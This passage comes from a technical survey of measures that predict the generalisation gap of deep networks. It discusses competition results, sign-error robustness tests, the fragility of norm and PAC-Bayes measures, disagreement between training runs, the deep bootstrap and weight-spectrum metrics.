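Neither quantity depends on the scale of the weights, which makes networks of different shapes easier to compare. According to Natekar and Sharma, 1% of the training images is enough to compute them. The table compares the winning entry with another measure they tested, the margins of blended images. "Network in Network" is a convolutional design that alternates ordinary filters with filters one pixel wide.

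| Task | Dataset | Network | Winning entry | Margins of blended images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 | SVHN | Network in Network | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | Convolutional, batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | Convolutional, no batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | Network in Network | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | Network in Network | 12.59 | 21.98 |
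| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | VGG-like | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning entry averaged 22.92 over the last four tasks, which is the final score that Natekar reports. The margins of blended images scored higher than the winning entry on each of the first four tasks but averaged 13.9 on the last four. Someone choosing between the two measures on the tasks available before the final would therefore have chosen the one that did worse in the final.

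The winning entry scored 0.00 on one set of CIFAR-10 networks and 25.86 on another, so the dataset alone does not explain the differences in score. Both measures did worst on the two VGG-like tasks. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of layer. When Natekar and Sharma used the Davies-Bouldin index alone on task 1, it scored 1.76 at the first layer and 25.22 at the third layer from the end. They used the first layer by default because it is the most comparable between unknown architectures.

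Natekar and Sharma also tested some older measures on tasks 1 and 2. On SVHN, all of them scored well below the winning entry, and the best, a simple version of sharpness, scored 15.85. On CIFAR-10, sharpness scored 1.77, above the winning entry's 0.00 but still close to zero. VC dimension scored zero on both tasks.

### Response curves and constrained margins

The winning entry blends images only in equal parts. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, varied the strength of the blend from zero to one half and recorded the network's accuracy at each step. They summarised the resulting curve as a Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. The score compares the running total of accuracy up to each strength with that of an ideal network whose accuracy stays at 100%.

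Suppose two networks both have 80% accuracy on half-and-half blends. One network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% as blending increases, which gives a Gi-score of 0.07. The other's drops to 80% almost immediately and stays there, which gives 0.2. Testing only on half-and-half blends would not distinguish them. Schiff and colleagues found pairs of real networks like this, with nearly equal accuracy on half-and-half blends but clearly different generalisation gaps.

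Over all eight tasks, however, the best single Gi-score averaged 21.41, and the winning entry averaged 21.43. A combination of the Gi-score with half-and-half blending averaged 23.62, but it can only be computed for a collection of networks, not for a single network. Transfer between tasks was as uneven as before. The best single Gi-score scored 41.75 on SVHN and 0.84 on task 1. Another combination scored 24.84 on task 1, far more than most methods, and 1.64 on task 4.

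Schiff and colleagues compared many versions of their scores on tasks that were already public, so their best average is probably slightly inflated, whereas the competition's winners had to commit to an entry before the final. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the scores work.

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, re-examined margins on the competition's networks. Networks with large margins often did not have small test errors, and margins measured on the input pixels were generally poor predictors. The nearest image that changes a network's prediction often looks identical to the original, so the distance to it may have little to do with how real photographs differ.

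Mouton therefore restricted the search to the dataset's principal components, the directions in which its images vary most. These constrained margins generally predicted the gap better than other margin measures and outperformed other recent measures on the competition's benchmark. The experiments cover small images and networks of at most 12 layers, because large architectures such as ResNets required too much computation.

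### Correlation and cause

A measure can correlate with the generalisation gap without affecting it, because a setting such as batch size may change both. Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards capturing causation, and designed the conditional mutual information test to help detect such non-causal correlations.

The test assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure, and it holds at most two of the seven hyperparameters fixed, so a measure that indirectly reflects the others can still pass.

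Their own baselines show how far such indirect knowledge goes. For each hyperparameter, they recorded how well a common rule of thumb predicts the gap:

| Rule of thumb for a smaller gap | ψ |
|---|---|
| More dropout | 0.969 |
| Deeper network | 0.909 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.735 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.733 |
| Smaller batches | 0.652 |
| Wider network | 0.171 |
| SGD with momentum rather than Adam, and Adam rather than RMSProp | −0.055 |

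A score that adds up how well a network's settings follow these rules would have the same seven values of ψ, and so a Ψ of 0.59. That is higher than the 0.516 of magnitude-aware sharpness, the best of the 40 measures. But the score could be computed without the trained weights, and it would not explain why networks generalise.

Correlations are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. When only dropout increases, the gap shrinks but the spectral bound grows, so the spectral bound cannot explain why dropout helps. Because Ψ is an average, a measure with a good Ψ may still be wrong about one hyperparameter.

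Training networks to have a low value of the measure, as SAM does for sharpness, tests more directly whether low values improve generalisation. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the extra objective can make training harder, so a poor result may be only weak evidence against the measure. They add that ordinary training may already be biased towards low values, and researchers cannot remove that bias for comparison.

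Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images would rule out every hyperparameter as a common cause. The competition's organisers agree that a good measure should rank such networks too. But in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, the accuracy of repeated runs varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about as much as the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. Ranking these networks reliably would take a much larger test set than CIFAR-10 has.

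## Testing the measures under changed conditions

Jiang and colleagues ranked the measures by Ψ, which is an average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that averaging hides the failures that matter, and that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its worst prediction. It therefore judges each measure by its worst case.

### Sign-error and robust sign-error

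They compare two training configurations that differ in a single hyperparameter, for instance networks with three and four blocks of layers and everything else equal. They call such a pair of configurations an environment. They train each configuration from ten random seeds and check, for every pairing of runs, whether the measure puts the two runs in the right order:

sign-error = average over pairs of ½ · [1 − sign(G′ − G) · sign(C′ − C)]

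Here G and G′ are the generalisation gaps of the two runs, and C and C′ are the values of the measure. A pair adds 0 if the measure puts the two gaps in the right order, 1 if it puts them in the wrong order and ½ if it has the same value for both runs. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment.

Suppose a measure orders every pair correctly in nine environments and every pair wrongly in the tenth. Its average sign-error is 0.1, which corresponds to a Ψ of about 0.8, higher than that of any of the 40 measures of Jiang and colleagues. But its robust sign-error is 1, the worst possible value.

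### 1.6 million pairs of runs

Dziugaite and colleagues trained Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000 images. This gave 1,000 configurations and 10,000 runs, of which 300 did not fit the training images closely enough. As in the earlier study, they trained every network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, and they used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout. They evaluated 24 measures on 16,000 environments, which are pairs of configurations counted in both orders. Each environment contains 100 pairs of runs, for a total of 1.6 million.

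They also removed comparisons too close to settle with a test set of 10,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the probability that the measured order of two gaps is the true one, and they kept a pair only if this limit exceeded one half. This removed pairs whose gaps differed by less than about two percentage points. They gave more weight to pairs with larger differences and dropped any environment with too few useful pairs.

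Each of the 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that it ordered all the remaining pairs wrongly in at least one environment.

That result is weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because a single failure among thousands of environments is enough to give a measure a robust sign-error of 1. When every measure scores 1, the score does not separate good measures from bad ones. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the 90th percentile of the sign-error and examine each hyperparameter separately.

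### Sample size, depth, width and learning rate

Most measures correctly predicted that more training images reduce the gap. All 24 formulas divide by the square root of the number of images, which lowers the measure as images are added, but the norms in the numerator can grow faster than that square root. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) did so in some of the shallowest and narrowest networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same kind of growth on MNIST, but only by looking for it, whereas the worst-case analysis detected it automatically.

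The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. Every measure failed completely in at least one environment, and many failed in most of them. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, including magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues. This measure correctly predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four, was partly right from three to six, and was wrong from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

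Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments remained after the noise filter, because widening these networks rarely changed the generalisation gap by enough to measure. Across those 328, all measures had robust sign-errors close to 1.

Norm-based measures predicted the generalisation gap better than the others when only the learning rate changed. This suggests that they capture something real about training, although they remain poor predictors as a group.

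### Disagreements with the earlier study

The two studies differ most on depth. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that tracked it well, but in the CIFAR-10 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues, no measure did much better than chance, even on average.

Several design differences could explain the disagreement. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout, while none in the later study did. The earlier study compared networks with two, four and eight blocks, and the later one compared every depth from two to six. The earlier study also kept the noisy comparisons, which Dziugaite and colleagues found generally raise the average sign-error. It analysed CIFAR-10 and SVHN separately, whereas the main analysis of the later study combines them. If dropout is the reason, the measure does not explain the effect of depth, because it succeeds only when networks use dropout.

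In both studies, however, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes sharpness measures did well on average, and the spectral measures did poorly. On CIFAR-10, most measures were poor at predicting how the generalisation gap changes with network width, though the path norm and magnitude-aware sharpness were among the better ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the gap, rather than which of two gaps was larger. For each measure C, they fitted one formula, a · C + b with a at least 0, to minimise the worst squared error over all 1,000 configurations. Many measures beat a baseline that predicted the same gap for every network, and the flatness and path-norm measures were again among the best. The measures therefore carry some information that transfers between configurations, but not enough to predict the effect of every change correctly.

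Worst-case tests should also be limited in the changes they cover. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a norm-based bound can be informative for a linear classifier trained to have a small norm, yet doubling the weights after training raises the bound without changing any prediction. Requiring a measure to work under every possible change would rule out this bound, even though it works for the classifiers that the training method produces. They ask only for robustness over a stated family of changes, so a claim that a measure is robust applies only to that family.

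### Small changes to training

Zhang and Louis, who criticised compression bounds for their large training error, tested a wider set of measures for what they call fragility. A measure is fragile if a small change to training makes it change greatly or reverse its trend while barely affecting test error.

Their clearest example is the path norm, in the variant with squares, of a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST. This dataset has ten classes of small grey pictures of clothing. They varied the number of training images from 100 to 50,000 and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate:

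| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not stabilise it.

Zhang and Louis suspect that the optimisers tend to reach different solutions. They work out the effect of such a difference in a simpler case, linear regression with more weights than examples. Suppose training selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of |w|^p, for some p between 1 and 2. As examples are added, the ℓr norm of that solution keeps changing in one direction if r < 2(p − 1) and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). The ℓ1 norm, for example, levels off when p = 1.4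 but not when p = 1.8. The same norm can therefore follow different trends depending on which solution training selects. It is a conjecture that this also explains the ResNet-50's behaviour.

The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. On FashionMNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, SGD reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and the path norm then slowly declined. Adam reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the path norm was still rising afterwards. A likely reason is that weights can keep growing under cross-entropy long after the predictions have stopped changing.

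Label noise produced the oddest reversals, with the path norm falling or rising depending on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 FashionMNIST images, merged into two classes, and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as more labels were corrupted. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. The path norm therefore fails a graded version of the random-label test at the lower learning rate.

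### How much the measures vary at equal test error

Most of these examples use FashionMNIST, and the CIFAR-10 examples are milder. As the training set grew, the distance from initialisation of a ResNet-50 trained with Adam stayed level and then collapsed at one learning rate but declined smoothly at another, although accuracy was similar.

To compare datasets more systematically, Zhang and Louis took all pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point and computed the median of |log C − log C′|, where C and C′ are the values of a measure for the two networks. The exponential of this median is the typical ratio between the values for two networks that are about equally accurate. The runs varied in learning rate, optimiser, stopping rule and random seed. The table gives this ratio for two of the three architectures they used.

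| Measure | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | FashionMNIST, Network in Network | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | FashionMNIST, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| PAC-Bayes with the size of the weights | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Path norm | 1.28 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 4.66 |
| Product of spectral norms | 38 | about 2,600 | about 10^70 | about 10^83 |

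The path norm is fairly stable for Network in Network on CIFAR-10, the combination closest to the earlier ranking studies, but much less stable for the deeper network, so those studies may have understated the problem. Random seeds explain only part of the variation, because for many measures, runs with different hyperparameters differed clearly more than runs that differed only in their seed.

Parameter count has a perfect stability score but predicts the gap poorly, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge. The score also leaves out how much a measure varies between networks with different test errors. A measure that varies by a factor of three at equal error could still rank networks well if it differed a thousandfold between good and bad ones.

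### A PAC-Bayes measure that ignores the dataset

The PAC-Bayes measure in the third row of the table combines the size of the weights with the amount of noise they tolerate. It is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, and Zhang and Louis describe it as one of the most trusted measures of its kind. They computed it for ResNet-50s trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell at different rates on the three datasets as the training set grew. The measure had nearly the same value on all three, and nearly the same slope against training set size.

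This is a serious failure for a capacity measure, because the difference between datasets is much easier to detect than the difference between two well-tuned networks on one dataset. Studies that rank networks separately on each dataset cannot reveal this failure.

### Larger weights, same predictions

Comparing SGD with Adam leaves room for doubt, since the two optimisers find different functions even when their test errors agree. Zhang and Louis therefore also use their learning-rate schedule that inflates the weights of a normalised network without changing its predictions. In such a network, multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number c leaves the function unchanged. The argument, leaving out momentum, then runs as follows:

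1. Multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c, because the same change in the function now takes a step c times as long.
2. If the learning rate is c² times as large, the training step is c²/c = c times as long. The new weights are then c times what they would have been, and the function is unchanged.
3. Suppose c grows by a small fixed factor at every step. The learning rate then has to grow exponentially, and a reduced weight decay lets the weights grow at the required rate.

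A run with a constant learning rate and weight decay thus computes exactly the same function at every step as a run with an exponentially growing learning rate. If the ratio c between their weights grows by 0.1% per step, the second run's weights are about 22,000 times as large as the first's after 10,000 steps.

When Zhang and Louis increased the growth factor for a fully connected network on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error hardly changed.

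This is conclusive for measures computed on the raw weights. It probably does not apply to the rankings of Jiang and colleagues or Dziugaite and colleagues, who merged batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights before computing the measures. Batch normalisation divides out the scale of the weights that feed into it, so merging should cancel the inflation.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

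As a contrast, Zhang and Louis use a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020. It does not depend on the trained weights at all. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights labels all n training images correctly, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the choice of classifier,

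−log(1 − true error) < ( log(1/P(S)) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

This is a PAC-Bayes bound for a classifier drawn at random from the prior after removing every function that makes a mistake on the training set S. Each remaining function becomes 1/P(S) times as likely as before, where P(S) is the prior probability of fitting S, so the KL divergence from the prior is log(1/P(S)).

If P(S) is e^−2,000 for 10,000 images, the bound on the true error is about 18% when δ and γ are both 0.05. For random labels, the bound cannot be much below 50%, because a random two-way labelling of n images has a probability of 2^−n on average. The bound therefore passes the randomisation test, as Wilson's does.

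P(S) is far too small to estimate by drawing networks at random, so Zhang and Louis use a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that infinitely wide networks with random weights compute. On two-class versions of the datasets, the bound was lowest for MNIST, higher for FashionMNIST and highest for CIFAR-10, and it fell with the error on each as the training set grew. It also rose smoothly with the share of corrupted labels.

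They then rearranged the pixels of MNIST images, either in the same way for all images or independently at random, which destroys the information in them:

| Network | Pixels | Test error (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3 | 14.2 |
| Fully connected | Same rearrangement | about 3 | 14.2 |
| Fully connected | Independent rearrangements | 49 to 50 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4 to 2.5 | 10.1 |
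| ResNet-50 | Same rearrangement | 4.1 to 6.0 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Independent rearrangements | 44 to 46 | 50.4 |

The bound stays constant for the fully connected network and rises for the convolutional one, which relies on neighbouring pixels. The path norm of the ResNet-50s in this experiment ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and stopping rule.

The bound cannot explain any effect of training because it has the same value for SGD and Adam and for every learning rate. By the standard of Dziugaite and colleagues, its sign-error would therefore be exactly ½ whenever only the learning rate changes. It also could not have predicted that dropout narrows the gap, the most reliable rule of thumb in the study of Jiang and colleagues.

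### Objections to the fragility tests

Zhang and Louis answer several objections, including the argument that a good measure should change with the optimiser because optimisers affect generalisation. They agree, but object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when test error does not. Their reply is strongest for the exponential schedule, where the function is provably the same. It is weaker for the comparison of SGD and Adam, because two networks with equal test error can make different mistakes, and a measure might legitimately reflect that.

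Zhang and Louis report that they still found reversals when they tested normalised and margin-based variants of the measures. In their table, however, the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measures were far more stable than the rest. This partly supports an objection others might raise, that better versions of the measures, such as normalised sharpness or margins taken from the whole distribution, already solve the problem.

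The Gaussian process is also an imperfect model of real networks, which have finite width, learn features that the infinitely wide limit lacks, and usually train with augmentation. The bound applies to a randomly drawn classifier, not the network someone actually uses. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and treat the bound as a reference point for testing other measures. They want anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it responds to the optimiser and learning rate, to harder data, and to training beyond a perfect fit.

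### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images

The tests so far use test images from the same distribution as the training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether the measures still rank networks correctly when the test images are altered. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise to the test set, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly altered images. They defined the gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images.

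They trained a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network in Network with many hyperparameter settings, and computed more than 40 measures from the original training data. Two families of measures were new to such benchmarks: calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with how often it is right, and information criteria, which estimate a penalty for the effective number of parameters. The table gives the average Ψ of each family.

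| Family of measures | ResNet, clean | ResNet, corrupted | Network in Network, clean | Network in Network, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.126 | 0.101 | −0.016 | 0.172 |
| Gradient size and noise | 0.064 | 0.108 | −0.086 | 0.237 |
| Calibration and confidence | 0.062 | 0.092 | −0.016 | 0.355 |
| Information criteria | 0.007 | 0.062 | −0.085 | 0.133 |
| Norms and margins | 0.070 | 0.029 | −0.048 | −0.037 |
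| Parameter count and simple output statistics | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.013 | −0.113 |

How well a family of measures does on clean images is evidently a poor guide to how well it does on corrupted ones. Calibration had no value for Network in Network on clean images and was the best family on corrupted ones, but in the other two architectures its Ψ on corrupted images was below 0.1. The clean values are also far below the 0.516 that magnitude-aware sharpness reached in the study of Jiang and colleagues. The two studies' values are not directly comparable, because a family's average is lower than its best member's value and because Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs instead of to the same loss.

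The results of their sign-error analysis again depended on which hyperparameter changed. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but a broad range did well when weight decay changed.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 groups. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the network in the group with the smallest gap on altered images and 1 for the one with the largest. Mean regret was 0.132 for a version of sharpness, 0.135 for the sensitivity of the loss to the input pixels, 0.178 for accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for a random choice. The uncertainty intervals of the first three overlap heavily, so neither measure has a clear advantage over validation accuracy. The comparison also excluded networks with a training loss above 0.01, a threshold they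 had not fixed in advance. A small gap also does not guarantee high accuracy on altered images.

### Comparable work on ImageNet

The large benchmarks of this kind use images of 32 by 32 pixels, and none covers ImageNet. One reason is the computation required. These studies train thousands of networks, and at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a pass through the ImageNet training set involves about 1,250 times as many pixels as a pass through CIFAR-10. Another reason is that practical ImageNet networks, which rely on augmentation, are hard to stop at the same low training loss.

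Existing ImageNet studies each cover one kind of measure. Gonon and colleagues computed path norms for a handful of pretrained ResNets, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compared versions of sharpness on groups of vision transformers. The survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) plotted error rates against a norm-based measure for 12 ImageNet classifiers. Training error had fallen considerably over the years, but the survey found no clear relationship between complexity and the amount of overfitting. With only 12 networks, and so 66 pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. The networks also differed in architecture, training recipe and year all at once, so the comparison could not have shown what caused any correlation.

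## Predicting test error from data instead of capacity

The capacity measures in the last two sections use only the trained network and its training images to predict the generalisation gap. Prediction is much easier with a little more information, such as unlabelled test images, a second trained network or the test errors of smaller networks. Methods that use this information predict test error, which equals the gap for any network that classifies all its training images correctly.

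### Disagreement between two training runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. They counted how often the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test images. If each network misclassifies 10% of the images, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0% (identical mistakes) to 20% (no mistakes in common). In practice it was close to the test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same result in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of images. It is more surprising for networks trained on the same images, whose predictions one would expect to be much more alike.

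The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18s, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the images | 33.5 | 30.2 |

The disagreement rate also tracked test error as width, depth, batch size and other settings varied, with Kendall's τ generally above 0.85. This fell to about 0.6 among networks that all used data augmentation, or all trained without it, so part of the high correlation comes from the large effect of augmentation. That is still higher than the 0.484 of magnitude-aware sharpness in the 2019 study of 40 measures, although the two studies used different networks.

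### Calibration

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose someone trains the same architecture many times and lets the networks vote on each image. The vote is calibrated if, among the images that a share q of the networks call "cat", a share q really are cats. For two classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the images that a share q of the networks call "cat" and the rest call "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q).
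2. If the vote is calibrated, a share q of these images are cats. A random network is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q.
3. Its error on these images is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).
4. This holds for every value of q, so the average disagreement equals the average test error.

Suppose 70% of trained networks label each image in a group "cat" and the rest label it "not cat". If 70% of the images are cats, two randomly chosen networks disagree on 42% of the images on average, and the networks' average error is also 42%. If only half of the images were cats, the networks would still disagree on 42% of the images, but their error would be 50%.

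When calibration is imperfect, the average disagreement and the average test error differ by at most the calibration error, which sums the mismatch between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels and classes. For runs that differed only in their starting weights, this bound was 9.8 points and the actual difference was 3.0. The theory concerns averages over many networks, and Jiang and colleagues do not fully explain why a single pair gives a good estimate even though a vote between two networks is badly calibrated.

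Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. Checking whether a vote is calibrated on new images requires their labels, and anyone with the labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think calibration is a reasonable assumption when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

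Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even on the CIFAR-10 test set, and worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship between disagreement and test error therefore seems more reliable than the calibration bound meant to explain it.

Disagreement also misses errors that the networks share, such as those on the mislabelled ImageNet images that every classifier in Guo's study got wrong. If two networks both recognise the true class in such an image, they agree, but the test set counts both predictions as errors.

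Labels are most often missing when the images come from a new source, which is also when methods of this kind are least reliable. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, disagreement matched test error for many combinations of training and test style but did not for others, such as pre-trained networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that many methods for choosing a network without labels correlate poorly or even negatively with accuracy on the new images. It uses agreement between networks only as a starting point for choosing which images to label.

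### Training on fresh images

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, split test error into two parts, neither of which is the training error:

test error = test error of a twin trained on fresh images + difference between the network and its twin

The twin has the same architecture and optimiser and trains for the same number of steps, but it uses no image twice. Its test error therefore depends only on how quickly it learns. If the difference in test error between the two networks is always small, explaining why a network generalises means explaining how quickly its twin learns.

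Testing this on CIFAR-10 would take millions of extra images, so the paper introduces a substitute, CIFAR-5m. It contains six million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, labelled by a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. A Wide ResNet trained on 50,000 of these images reached 91.2% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set.

Each ordinary network trained on 50,000 images for up to 100 epochs, while its twin made one pass through up to five million images. Both stopped training when the ordinary network's training error fell to 1%. After that point, the ordinary network would hardly change, but the twin would keep improving.

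The comparison uses the soft-error, one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that for some kind of picture, 80% of the labels are "cat" and 20% are "dog", and nothing in the picture tells them apart. The twin learns to always predict "cat" and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has fitted every training label predicts "dog" about a fifth of the time, so its error is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 32%. More data would not close this gap in error. The twin's soft-error is also 32%, because it gives "cat" a probability of 80%.

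On CIFAR-5m, the twins had very close soft-errors at three learning rates, for architectures from fully connected networks to DenseNets. For 500 randomly generated convolutional architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the twins' soft-errors were often within 3% of each other.

In the ImageNet version, networks learn to tell hunting dogs from birds. The ordinary networks trained on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs. Only 155,000 photographs were available, so the twins went through them almost eight times, with random cropping and flipping. The errors were again close, but this test is less demanding than the one on CIFAR-5m because the twins saw repeated images and the task is easy enough for a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 photographs to reach 95% accuracy.

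The most informative comparison is between a convolutional network with 6.6 million weights and a fully connected network with 1.17 billion, which can compute every function that the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster than the fully connected network when both were trained on fresh images. Each network had nearly the same test error whether it was trained on fresh images or reused the same 50,000.

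In this account, the twin's learning curve on fresh images does not depend on the number of training images, so the same curve approximately describes networks trained on any reasonably large set. A larger set mainly lets the ordinary network follow that curve for longer before it has fitted its images. Data augmentation had a similar effect on a ResNet-18. It barely changed the twin but delayed the point at which the ordinary network stopped improving.

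The two networks do not always perform similarly on test data. The difference was larger with few training images and without augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression or when test error rises and falls during training. Test cross-entropy differed greatly even where soft-error matched. The framework also does not explain why convolutional networks learn faster from photographs.

### Weights of published networks

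In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) computed metrics from the weights of publicly available pretrained networks, without using any images, and compared them with the published accuracies. For each weight matrix W, they fitted a power law, λ^−α, to the distribution of the large eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. A small exponent α means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, which they interpret as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales. Their main metric averages α · log λ_max over the layers, where λ_max is the layer's largest eigenvalue.

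For the five PyTorch ResNets and the four DenseNets, both this metric and the ordinary matrix norms put the networks in exact order of accuracy (τ = −1, because lower values go with higher accuracy). Among 19 ResNets from another collection, τ was −0.89 for this metric and −0.79 for the norms.

These results are weaker than they look, because the networks within each PyTorch series differ mainly in depth, and counting layers also ranks the five ResNets correctly. The paper's broader average covers 108 of more than 400 networks and includes only series in which the metrics correlated positively with test error, so it cannot show how often the metrics fail. Martin and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

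Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the comparison with the weights that PyTorch offered in May 2026. They also proposed a metric that needs only the last layer. Up to a constant, it is

½ · log( arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues )

It is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Eigenvalues of 1, 4 and 16 have an arithmetic mean of 7 and a geometric mean of 4, which gives 0.28. The table shows Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation from −1 to 1, between each metric and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. A good metric should have a correlation close to −1.

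| Networks | Spectral norm | Weighted exponent | Last-layer metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, old weights | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, old weights | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.48 |
| ResNets, 2026 weights | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| All without dropout, except transformers, 2026 weights | 0.35 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Networks with dropout | −0.66 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

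The older metrics lost most of their predictive value for ResNets when only the training changed, much as the path norm did when Zhang and Louis changed the optimiser. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the newer weights, which are finely tuned for accuracy, are over-regularised in some sense. Their own metric does better on these networks but fails for vision transformers and for most networks with dropout before the last layer.

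On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the metric correlated above 0.9 with the test cross-entropy of a ResNet-50 during training. But this required setting one of the metric's constants from the epoch with the lowest test error, which can't be identified without test labels. When the constant was computed from the weights at each epoch instead, the correlation was very poor.

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained a predictor on simple weight statistics from a collection of 120,000 small convolutional networks. The predictor's R² was above 0.98, so weights contain a lot of information about accuracy. However, training it required networks whose test accuracies were already known.

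### Learning-curve extrapolation

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set or the network grows. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted one formula to both. With n training images and m weights, they first define

e = a · n^−α + b · m^−β + c

where the constant c is the part that neither more data nor a larger network removes. The predicted test error is then

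ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²)

where ε₀ is the error of random guessing. When n or m is tiny, e is large and the prediction approaches ε₀. When e is small compared with the constant η, the prediction is proportional to e.

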